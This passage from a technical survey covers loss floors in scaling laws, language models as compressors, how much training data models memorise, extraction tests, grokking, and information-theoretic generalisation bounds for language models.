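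Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 2.44 bits per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of points on a published chart, fitted the same formula and got 2.62. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The difference of 0.18 bits is large compared with the structure left to learn under the formula. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, the formula predicts a loss 0.33 bits per token above E with the original constants and 0.23 with the refitted ones.

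The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng et al., 2025) fitted two formulas to results from 117 models trained on computer code. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.32 bits per token, while the more flexible Farseer formula gave a floor of zero and fitted better. The best of three larger test runs had a loss of 0.37 bits, so about 86% of that loss is noise under Hoffmann's formula and none of it is under Farseer. The Farseer fit also predicts that a model of 10 billion weights with unlimited data would reach about 0.20 bits, well below Hoffmann's floor, so a large enough experiment could show which formula is wrong.

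*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a third formula to 404 runs on ordinary text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted constants for transformers with only two layers. The table gives all these constants in bits.

| Fit | Data | Floor (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Web text | 2.44 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of the same runs | 2.62 |
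| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 404 runs on other text | 2.22 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 50 tokens of context | Educational web text | 4.59 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 100 tokens of context | The same text | 4.04 |
| Luo and colleagues, Hoffmann's formula | Code | 0.32 |
| Luo and colleagues, Farseer formula | The same runs | 0 |

Different data sets and tokenizers explain some of the spread, but several rows differ only in the fit or in the models. The two-layer models have a high floor partly because they see little context, and their floor includes whatever they can't learn, not just noise. The floor also depends on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss that models trained on one text can reach on another, so any mismatch between the two texts raises it.

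Margins of error on these constants can mislead. *Neural Scaling Universality* gives its constant to within 0.007 bits, but this margin assumes that the formula is right. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula is systematically wrong for unusual combinations of model size and amount of data, because it treats their effects as independent. Letting the two effects interact cut the average error on much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% in one set of experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. An error of 5% on Chinchilla's loss would be about 0.14 bits, more than half of what the refitted formula leaves to learn.

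Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula had no constant, so it predicts that loss falls toward zero. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the formula needs one in practice for text models. For six models of the Pythia family, adding a constant nearly doubled the estimated rate of improvement with size and cut the squared error almost tenfold. Needing a constant doesn't prove that there is a floor below which loss can't fall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that reconstruct a language model's activations, which a large enough network could do perfectly. The researchers expected no floor, but their formula fitted much worse without a constant. They suspect that part of the activations has little structure and that the networks learn this part extremely slowly. Such slow improvement looks like a constant over a limited range of sizes.

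### Sources with known entropy

With an artificial source, researchers know the entropy and can check how close a model comes to it. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point in a network and the next token is one of its neighbours, chosen at random. One experiment used 8,192 points with about 13 neighbours each, which gives an entropy of about 3.8 bits per step. Simply counting the transitions would give an excess loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. The transformers' excess loss shrank more slowly, roughly as D^(−0.75), but a power law plus a constant fitted their loss very well. This form is therefore reasonable in a case where a floor certainly exists.

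In one experiment, two-layer transformers were trained on text generated by small transformers with one, two or four layers. The results for the two-layer and four-layer sources were nearly identical, probably because a two-layer model can't learn whatever extra structure the four-layer source has. If so, that structure went into the residual as if it were noise.

They estimated the entropy of these sources only from fitted constants, because they thought a direct calculation would need exponentially many samples. That seems mistaken, because a generator assigns an exact probability to everything it writes, so its average code length on its own output directly estimates its entropy. Comparing that estimate with the fitted constant would test the scaling-law method on data much closer to real text than a random walk.

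### Better models and disagreeing models

Samples can show that part of a residual is structure, but not that the whole residual is noise. If a second model has a lower held-out loss than the first, the difference, apart from sampling error, must be structure that the first model missed.

Pooling the predictions of several models also gives a lower limit on what the average member missed, without a larger model. The loss of the pooled predictions can't go below the entropy, so any drop in loss from pooling comes from structure that the average member missed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this drop for 72 comparisons between public models, using web text from August 2026. In the Qwen family, their fits imply that when a model is 100 times larger, the loss that pooling can remove is 58% as large, and the excess loss that remains after pooling is 28% as large.

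Pooling can't remove errors that all the models share. If every model misses the same regularity, the models agree and the regularity looks like noise. Estimating these shared errors requires a value for the entropy. The researchers used 0.458 bits per byte, with alternatives from 0.375 to 0.481. Even this carefully chosen range has a width of about a quarter of the central value.

### Language models as compressors

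Compression records show how much apparent noise has turned out to be structure. The standard test files are enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, and enwik8, its first 100 million bytes. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* pays for smaller compressed versions and includes the decompression program in the measured size. Between 2006 and 2017, the best qualifying result for enwik8 fell from 1.47 to 1.22 bits per character, so about a sixth of the 2006 residual was structure.

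Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the size of the compressed enwik9 file plus the size of the decompressor. The March 2026 leader, nncp, uses a transformer and takes about 2.8 days to compress the file. Its decompressor is 0.6 megabytes, far too small to hold a large trained network, so the receiver has to train the network while decoding, as in prequential coding. The table compares nncp with other results, including the two from Delétang and colleagues described earlier.

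| Method | File | Is the model's size counted? | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | enwik9 | Yes | 2.58 |
| Network of 3.2 million weights (Delétang and colleagues) | enwik9 | Yes | 1.42 |
| Hutter Prize winner, 2024 | enwik9 | Yes | 0.89 |
| nncp | enwik9 | Yes | 0.86 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights (Delétang and colleagues) | enwik9 | No | 0.71 |
| Nacrith, 135 million weights | enwik8 | No | 0.94 |

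The last row comes from *Nacrith* (2026), which combines a small pretrained language model with simpler predictors. The best results are below Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, but they don't refute it because the files contain formatting code, which is easier to predict than prose.

Leaving out the model's size is reasonable when estimating the entropy of new text. If the size counts, large models can't achieve the best compression on a one-gigabyte file, however well they predict. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger that saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after about 800 terabytes of text. Large models are also slow. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models*, judged them highly impractical as compressors compared with traditional methods.

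### Memorised text and training loss

Training loss leaves out the information stored in the model's weights, so it understates the residual when the model has memorised examples. Suppose a text source has an entropy of 1 bit per character, and a model has memorised 10% of its training text word for word and predicts the rest as well as the entropy allows. Its training loss is about 0.9 bits per character because the weights store the other 0.1, but its loss on fresh text is still at least 1 bit.

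The prequential loss from a single pass through the data avoids most of this problem. Duplicated documents are an exception, because the model has already trained on the first copy when it reaches the second.

The same problem affects old test files. Wikipedia text from 2006 is probably in the training data of most language models, so a low code length on enwik9 may partly reflect memorisation. *Nacrith* therefore also tested a document published after its language model's training data ended, and needed 0.72 bits per byte. *Llamazip* (2025) reports that an earlier system, LLMZip, needed 0.84 bits per character on a document that was probably not in its training data. Pretrained models can therefore compress unseen text well, but these results don't show how much memorisation helped on Wikipedia, because the documents are different.

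*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a test for models that are too large for the Hutter Prize's size rule. To rule out memorisation, the models would be tested on edits that people make to Wikipedia after the models are submitted.

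## Memorised particulars and general patterns

A model trained on web pages learns how English sentences work, and it may also learn the telephone number on one page. Both lower its loss on the training data, but only the knowledge of English helps it predict new pages. The information it captures therefore includes general patterns and memorised particulars, and most measures of it count the two together.

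### Knowledge of the source and knowledge of the examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, separate the two by imagining an observer who knows the source P exactly but has not seen the training set X. Anything this observer can work out about X from the trained model M must concern the particular examples, because the observer has nothing left to learn about the source. The amount is the conditional mutual information

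$$I(X;M\mid P) = H(X\mid P) - H(X\mid M,P)$$

The model depends on the source only through the training set, so the total splits exactly:

$$I(X;M) = I(P;M) + I(X;M\mid P)$$

The coin model's single weight is the fraction of heads. It holds 4.4 bits about the coin's bias, which is the general pattern, and 5.6 bits about the particular run, which are memorised particulars. An observer who already knew the bias would still learn those 5.6 bits from the model.

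The definition needs a learner who starts out uncertain about the source. As Brown and colleagues point out, a learner who already knew P could write down the best predictor without looking at the data, and would memorise nothing. (They used the definition to prove that some tasks force every nearly optimal learner to memorise irrelevant detail.)

It also averages over all the sources and training sets that might have occurred, whereas people usually ask about one model and one text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, replace the entropies with Kolmogorov complexities. A reference model θ stands in for knowledge of the source, and the unintended memorisation of a text x by the trained model θ̂ is

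$$K(x\mid\theta) - K(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta)$$

This is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the description of x for someone who already has the reference model. No algorithm computes it, so they estimate it from the code lengths that the two models assign:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\hat\theta}(x)}$$

One example is a training text that asks for 2^100 and gives the answer. An arbitrary 31-digit number takes about 103 bits to write down, so a model that reproduces the answer might seem to have stored 103 bits. But a reference model that can do arithmetic also gives the right answer a high probability, so the difference between the number of bits the two models need to encode it is close to zero. With a reference model that can't multiply, the same text would count as about 103 bits of memorisation.

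Adding up these amounts over a training set can miss some memorisation. If the examples are independent draws from the source, the sum is on average at most what the model has memorised about the whole set, and it can be less. For example, a model that stored only whether two fair coin tosses matched would contain 1 bit of information about the pair but none about either toss alone.

### Capacity for random strings

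Random strings remove the need for a reference model because they contain no general patterns, so every bit a model saves on them is memorised. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so one string takes 704 bits to write down. They trained models of the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), for a million steps on sets of different sizes.

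The models memorised small training sets almost completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at a ceiling, the model's capacity, which was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The headline figure for capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of about 3.5 for 16-bit bfloat16 weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the storage therefore raised capacity by less than 10%.

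A model with 6.86 million parameters could store 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. One of the paper's charts gives this capacity as 23.9 MB, which would be about 28 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits each weight occupies. The unit should be megabits, since 25.1 million bits is 23.9 megabits of 2^20 bits each. The June 2025 revision still has the error.

Once the training set exceeds the model's capacity, adding more strings only spreads the same number of memorised bits over more of them. With ten times as many strings as the model can hold, it saves an average of about 70 of each string's 704 bits. This memorisation doesn't help the model predict new strings, so none of it would count toward EDL.

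### Why capacity estimates differ

Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth date and an employer, and varied the wording. They used a model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained very small transformers to give the label randomly assigned to each random four-token input.

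| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.8 |

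Training time probably explains some of the spread. Training on random strings ran for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a model at the edge of its capacity saw each string about 57,000 times. Each invented biography appeared at most 1,000 times, and cutting that to 100 halved the capacity. Song and Ye stopped after at most 5,000 passes through their data. They also used strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both discourage memorisation. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Song and Ye describe their results as storage achieved in these runs, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

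The tasks also differ, because a fact about an invented person counts as stored only if the model can produce it after differently worded sentences, while a random string always appears in the same form. Rounding the weights to 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity for facts, so number format is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two larger figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and calls 3.6 a refinement of 2. That is misleading, because the experiments measured different things. The figure for facts is more relevant to which questions a model can answer, while the figure for random strings is more relevant to how much of its training data it could contain.

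Neither figure necessarily applies to ordinary text, because capacity also depends on what else is in the data and how easily the model can distinguish the useful text from the rest. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed a model each biography 100 times but mixed in seven times as many tokens of useless text, its capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token in front of every biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, apparently because the model could then recognise the text worth learning.

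A model needs some of its weights for general patterns, which leaves less room for particulars. But 3.6 bits per parameter isn't a proven maximum, because gradient descent might store more of some other kind of data. The only certain limit is the number of bits in the weights file.

### Training sets larger than the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, again in passages of 64 tokens. They removed all duplicates, including the 1 to 2% of passages that became identical when they cut documents to this length. Their reference model was larger and trained on the full collection of text.

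On small training sets, the models memorised particulars, as they had with random strings. This unintended memorisation rose with the size of the set until it approached the model's capacity, then fell as the set grew further. The researchers' explanation is that a model without room for every passage can still lower its loss by storing what the passages have in common.

This coincided with double descent, a pattern in which held-out loss falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its training set grows. In these runs, the second fall began at roughly the point where the data set became larger than the model's capacity.

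Extraction, which means getting a model to output its training text, also became less successful as the training set grew. A model trained on a very small set could always complete a training passage given its first 32 tokens. With larger sets, the success rate levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the model had never seen. Successful extraction from models trained on the largest sets was therefore no evidence of memorisation on average, because a good model of English would produce these completions anyway.

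Some of the measured fall in memorisation comes from the choice of reference model. Once the training set is large, a small model predicts ordinary text worse than the larger reference model does. If the gap is 0.3 bits per token, it lowers the score of every 64-token passage by about 19 bits, whatever the model has memorised. The extraction results don't depend on the reference model and also show a fall, so at least part of it is probably real.

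The paper also gives a formula for how reliably someone can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training set. The printed formula divides the model's capacity by the size of the data set, but the fitted constants and the paper's own table of predictions make sense only if that ratio is inverted. Read that way, the formula predicts that, for a given model, the members of a larger data set are harder to identify.

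### Grokking

The 2025 abstract described the shift beyond capacity as the point where "grokking" begins. The word usually refers to a delay within a single training run, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly but starts to get new examples right only much later. *How much can language models memorize?*, the paper's 2026 conference version, keeps the figure of 3.6 bits but drops "grokking" from its abstract.

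Song and Ye studied grokking in division modulo a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained small transformers on half of the possible equations and tested them on the rest. A network can memorise the answers or learn a rule that produces all of them.

A network with enough parameters to memorise the answers does not always grok. For p = 107, the training set has 5,671 equations, whose answers would take about 38,000 bits to memorise. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that requires about 49,000 parameters. At least one of ten runs with about 137,000 parameters learned the rule without delay.

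They explain this as a race between two timescales. The generalisation time is the number of passes through the data that a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen equations. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit random labels with the same number of bits. It depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

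Memorising labels that fill a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and memorising labels that fill half of it takes about 3,100. Larger networks therefore memorise a given set much faster. They also generalise faster, but by a smaller margin. A small network learns the rule before it could have memorised the answers, while a large one memorises them first and generalises later (grokking).

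Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely predicted the order in which grokking appeared (rank correlation 0.988), but consistent grokking started at networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Curves fitted to the same primes implied that above p ≈ 168 no size of network would grok in every run. There were five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191, and none among the sizes tried at 193, 197 and 199. The predictions need new constants for each training setup, and the random-label runs are only a stand-in for memorisation during the real task.

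Together with the web-text results, this suggests that capacity limits how much a model can memorise but does not determine whether it will. A network with spare capacity may still learn the general rule if the rule is quicker to learn. After grokking, the estimate of unintended memorisation can be close to zero even though the network still gives every training answer, because a reference model that has learned the rule gives the same answers.

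### Imperfect reference models and counterfactual memorisation

Except for arithmetic and random strings, nobody has a perfect model of the source, and an imperfect reference model can make the estimate of memorisation too high or too low. Suppose an ideal model of English needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, so the true saving is 150 bits. A weak reference model might need 260 bits, and 60 bits of ordinary English would count as memorisation. A reference model trained on the same passage might need only 80 bits, and the estimate would drop to 30. Training the reference model on more data makes it better at English but also makes it more likely that the data includes the passage.

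Counterfactual memorisation avoids most of this by using reference models that had the same training except for the passage in question. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the definition as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\left[L(A(S),x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\left[L(A(S),x)\right]$$

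where A is the training method, S is a random part of the data and L is a score for how well a model does on x. If the score is the logarithm of the probability, this is the same difference in code lengths as before, averaged over many training runs. Everything the models learn from the rest of the data cancels out.

This approach requires a great deal of training. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a model of 124 million weights for each of the 50 sequences they examined. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private information in language models, shows that a single pair of models trained the same way on a random split of the data gives an unbiased estimate. However, the estimate for any one text is noisy because it depends on the particular split and on chance in training.

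A substitute for counterfactual memorisation takes less compute and needs only the finished model. It compares the probability of a continuation after its real beginning with its average probability after random beginnings. If "The murder was committed by" leads to "John Doe", the model may be producing a common placeholder name rather than a memorised sequence. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had labelled as memorised failed this test. On the 50 sequences above, the substitute had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which is high enough for rough filtering but not for deciding whether one text was memorised.

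Counterfactual memorisation can miss text that is repeated in the training data. If a software licence appears on 10,000 web pages, removing one copy hardly changes the model, so the licence scores near zero even if the model can reproduce it word for word. The definition with an all-knowing observer gives a similar answer, because an observer who knows how often the source produces the licence already knows its text. Whether such a passage is a particular or a pattern depends on how one describes the source.

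### Extraction and false positives

Extraction-based definitions count a text as memorised if the model can output it. Carlini (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models output more of their training text when the model is larger, the text is repeated more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. These tests need no retraining, and they count heavily repeated text as memorised, which matters to a lawyer or a person whose address has leaked.

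The main weakness of extraction tests is that a model can output a text it never memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes the usual standard as a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. Five-word matches such as "two cups on the table" are too common to show memorisation. A prompt can also supply the text, since a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

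Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace the fixed length with a comparison. They run the same test on training text and on similar text the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ended. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, completed 10-token endings 7.5% of the time for its training data and 1.8% of the time for the unseen entries. About a quarter of the apparent extractions would therefore be expected even if the model had memorised nothing.

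The test for a single passage ranks its score among the scores of unseen passages. With 999 unseen passages and a tolerated error rate of 1%, the passage has to score higher than the tenth-best unseen one. If the prompt gives the answer away, the unseen passages score just as highly and no passage meets the threshold. The unseen passages take the place of the reference model, so the method is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the passage being tested.

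This comparison also resolves the doubt about extraction raised by the web-text experiment. An extraction rate equal to the rate on unseen text shows no memorisation on average, but a single passage that scores far above every unseen one is still strong evidence that the model memorised it.

### Whole books

A model could store thousands of books word for word and still store close to zero bits per training token on average. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 250 billion bits, which is at most 0.025 bits per token when spread over 10 trillion training tokens. At 1 bit per character, a book the length of *The Great Gatsby* takes only about 270,000 bits, a millionth of the model's capacity.

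In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as extraction. This is a high bar, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% would only just reach it.

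Most of the models had not memorised most of the books by this measure. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only that book's opening words, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole text. Extraction rates for randomly chosen passages would not have shown this.

The 0.1% threshold misses most of the weaker memorisation. The 2026 study calibrated the same model against books it had not seen and found thresholds between 10^−27 and 10^−21 for 50 tokens. In code length, a passage counts as memorised if the model encodes it in fewer than about 70 to 90 bits, depending on the book, while the older rule required fewer than 10. Passages between the two thresholds are in the weights in some form. Those just below 0.1% would appear once in a few thousand samples, but those near the calibrated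 threshold are far too improbable to obtain by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison with unseen books and that the model is also nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found that text a model seemed to have forgotten could come back later in training without the model seeing it again. Further training on other data can also bring out memorised text. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted passages from *New York Times* articles. Extraction tests therefore give a lower limit on what a model has memorised, and how far that limit is from the true amount depends on how hard the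 testers tried.

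## Captured information and generalisation

A model that has memorised its training examples does better on them than on new ones. The generalisation gap is the model's held-out loss minus its training loss. A model that holds few bits about its training set can fit few of that set's chance features, so its gap should be small. Several theorems make this argument precise. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and, in their simplest form, that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does.

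### Why a short code limits the gap

If someone chooses a model before seeing the data, its training loss is an average of n independent numbers, and the probability that this average falls more than t below the held-out loss is at most e^(−2nt²). With a million examples, a shortfall of more than 0.01 has probability at most e^(−200).

Training breaks this argument because it chooses the model after seeing the data, and so favours models whose training loss happens to be too low. The remedy is a guarantee that covers every model training could have chosen. Suppose that a code, fixed in advance, gives model h a codeword of L(h) bits, and allow h a failure probability of δ·2^(−L(h)). By the Kraft inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model therefore satisfies

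$$\text{held-out loss}-\text{training loss} \le \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the simplest PAC-Bayes bound. In general, these bounds use a distribution P over models, chosen before seeing the data. For a model with noisy weights, the code length becomes KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution over the weights, as in the bits-back argument.

For a code of 100,000 bits, a million examples and 95% confidence, the numerator is 69,315 + 3 and the gap is at most 0.186. A model with a training error of 10% would have a held-out error of at most 29%. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds only 11 to the numerator, which depends almost entirely on the length of the code.

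| Code length (bits) | Bits per example | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 2,900,000 | 2.9 | 1.00 |

Losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the code exceeds about 2.9 bits per example.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. The bound also confirms that memorised random labels need a long code. If a network has stored a million random yes/no labels, its gap is 50 points, so with 95% probability its code must be at least about 720,000 bits long. The code must be fixed in advance to rule out Grünwald's one-digit codeword.

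### The mutual-information bound

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, replaced the code length with the mutual information between the weights w and the training set D. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the average gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(w;D)}{2n}}$$

with the information in nats. The proof compares two ways of pairing models with data sets:

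1. Pair each model with its own training set, and then with an unrelated set from the same source.
2. On the unrelated set, the model's expected loss equals its held-out loss, because training never saw that set. The average gap is therefore the difference between the model's average loss on the two kinds of set.
3. The KL divergence between the matched and the unrelated pairs is exactly I(w;D).
4. The loss on an unrelated set rarely strays more than about 1/√n from its average. Two distributions with a small KL divergence can't give such a stable quantity very different averages. In symbols, I(w;D) ≥ λ·gap − λ²/(8n) for every λ, and the best choice, λ = 4n·gap, gives I(w;D) ≥ 2n·gap².

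The source is fixed, so I(w;D) measures only the model's information about its particular examples. Information about the source adds nothing to the gap. For 1,000 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.7, the one-weight model holds about 5.9 bits of this information, and the bound is 0.045. If the loss is the squared difference between the model's estimate and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the true average gap is 0.0004, so the bound holds but is about a hundred times too high.

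The average code length is never less than the mutual information, so a learner whose models all fit in 100,000 bits again has an average gap of at most 0.19 on a million examples. This limits the average over training runs, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the gap in a particular run. Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved in *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) that a learner with d bits of mutual information has a gap above ε with probability less than (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1). With 100,000 bits and a million examples, 95% confidence requires an ε of 1, so the bound is useless. They also showed that this dependence on the confidence level can't be improved in general. A learner could memorise a million labels in one run in a million and ignore its data in the rest, and it would hold only about 1 bit on average. A short code for the model from a particular run rules out such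 memorisation in that run.

Xu and Raginsky also used information as a penalty during training. Minimising the training loss plus 1/β times the KL divergence from a fixed P gives the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights at random with probability proportional to P(w) times e^(−β × training loss). Its average gap is at most β/(2n). With a million examples and β = 1,000, the average gap is at most 0.0005, and of two models with equal P(w), one with a training loss lower by 0.01 is about 22,000 times more likely to be picked. With β = 0, the gap is zero because the algorithm ignores the data.

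### Telling training examples from fresh ones

Mutual information is infinite for most learners with continuous weights, even for one that merely copies a single example out of a million and so has almost no gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, removed this problem by changing what the model has to reveal. They draw 2n examples in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. Someone who sees all the pairs and the trained model then tries to work out the coin tosses. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the number of bits that the model provides about them:

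$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(w;U\mid \tilde{Z})$$

where U is the list of tosses and Z̃ the full set of pairs. A learner that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits, however many digits each example has, and the CMI never exceeds n bits.

The average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), with CMI again in nats. For a learner that fits its training data perfectly, a sharper bound limits the held-out loss itself to 3·CMI/n. If such a learner reveals which member it trained on for 10,000 of a million pairs, the first bound is 0.12 and the second is 0.02.

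### Bounds for language models

The simple bounds assume independent examples and a bounded loss, and language models satisfy neither assumption. Successive tokens depend on each other, and the loss on a token has no upper limit because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Whole documents could serve as independent examples, but modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Earlier document-level bounds required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which made it perform much worse.

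Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, instead used single tokens. In nats per token, their bound on the gap is

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{loss added by rounding}$$

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is, apart from a negligible term, the model's code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The largest term grows in proportion to C, rather than √C as in earlier token-level bounds, which makes it about three times smaller when C is 0.11.

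Their example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight, and weights rounded to 3 bits. The table converts their figures to bits.

| Part of the bound | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Code length, multiplied by the loss of a random guess | 1.8 |
| Mixing in random guesses, which limits the worst loss | 0.7 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.05 |
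| Total | 2.6 |

With a training loss of about 2.9 bits, the loss on new data is guaranteed to be at most about 5.5 bits. Random guessing would give 15.6 bits, so the guarantee is informative. It is also very loose, because the measured gap between training and test loss is extremely small for models trained in one pass.

Finzi and colleagues tested Pythia models at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per weight, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. The guaranteed loss fell as the models grew. This improvement came from lower training loss, less variation between tokens and less damage from rounding. The code-length term did not contribute, because it is the same at every size when each weight takes 4 bits and comes with 20 tokens. A loss-curve estimate suggested that the information in the models grew only with the square root of their size, which would make the gap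 vanish at large scale, but such an estimate is not the length of a message that rebuilds the model.

Requential coding produces such a message for a student model, and Qiu and colleagues put its length into the same formula. At about 1 bit per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the two largest terms add up to about 0.9 bits per token, compared with 2.9 at 4 bits per weight. Their bound was tighter than one based on a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that doesn't worsen the model.

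The guarantee also tightened with scale, because bits per weight fell as the models grew. For character-level text, the guaranteed gap was 0.38 bits per character for a model of 247 million weights. When every model trained on the same 2 billion characters, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. The guaranteed gap would shrink to zero if bits per weight kept falling indefinitely, but this extrapolates from a power law fitted to five models on each data set.

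### Overfitting on repeated data

The same bound shows how repeated data lead to overfitting. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but each pass made the code longer while the number of distinct tokens stayed the same. The code-length terms soon rose faster than the training loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass. A code based on rounded weights can't show this, because its length doesn't depend on the number of passes.

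The held-out loss may be lowest at a different point in training from where the guarantee is best. The formula multiplies every bit of code by a large constant, so it overstates the harm of extra bits, and the code never gets shorter when the student forgets something. The result is more useful as evidence that overfitting builds up gradually than as a guide to when training should stop.

### What a language-model bound certifies

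The guarantee bounds the average loss a model would have if each token in the training text were drawn again from the source, given the same preceding text. This differs from held-out loss on new documents, and Finzi and colleagues note that the connection between the two is not fully understood.

The difference could be large in principle. In the earlier example, a publisher has a stockpile of 100 trillion articles and sends out one at random each time. The first few sentences of an article would usually determine the rest, so redrawn tokens would nearly always be the same as the originals. A model that had memorised its million training articles would therefore predict the redrawn tokens almost perfectly, but it would do badly on almost every other article. Real text is less extreme, but long contexts in it are also nearly always unique.

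The certified model also differs from the one people would use. It has rounded weights in the 2025 bound, and in both bounds it mixes its predictions with random guesses. The guesses make up about C/(1 + C) of the mixture, or 12% at 4 bits per weight and 3% at 1 bit. The requential bound certifies only the student and gives no guarantee for the teacher, which trained on the real data in the ordinary way.

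### Small gaps in models that hold a lot

All these theorems show that capturing little information about the training examples is enough for a small generalisation gap. It isn't necessary, though, and researchers have found tasks where every accurate learner captures a lot of information about them.

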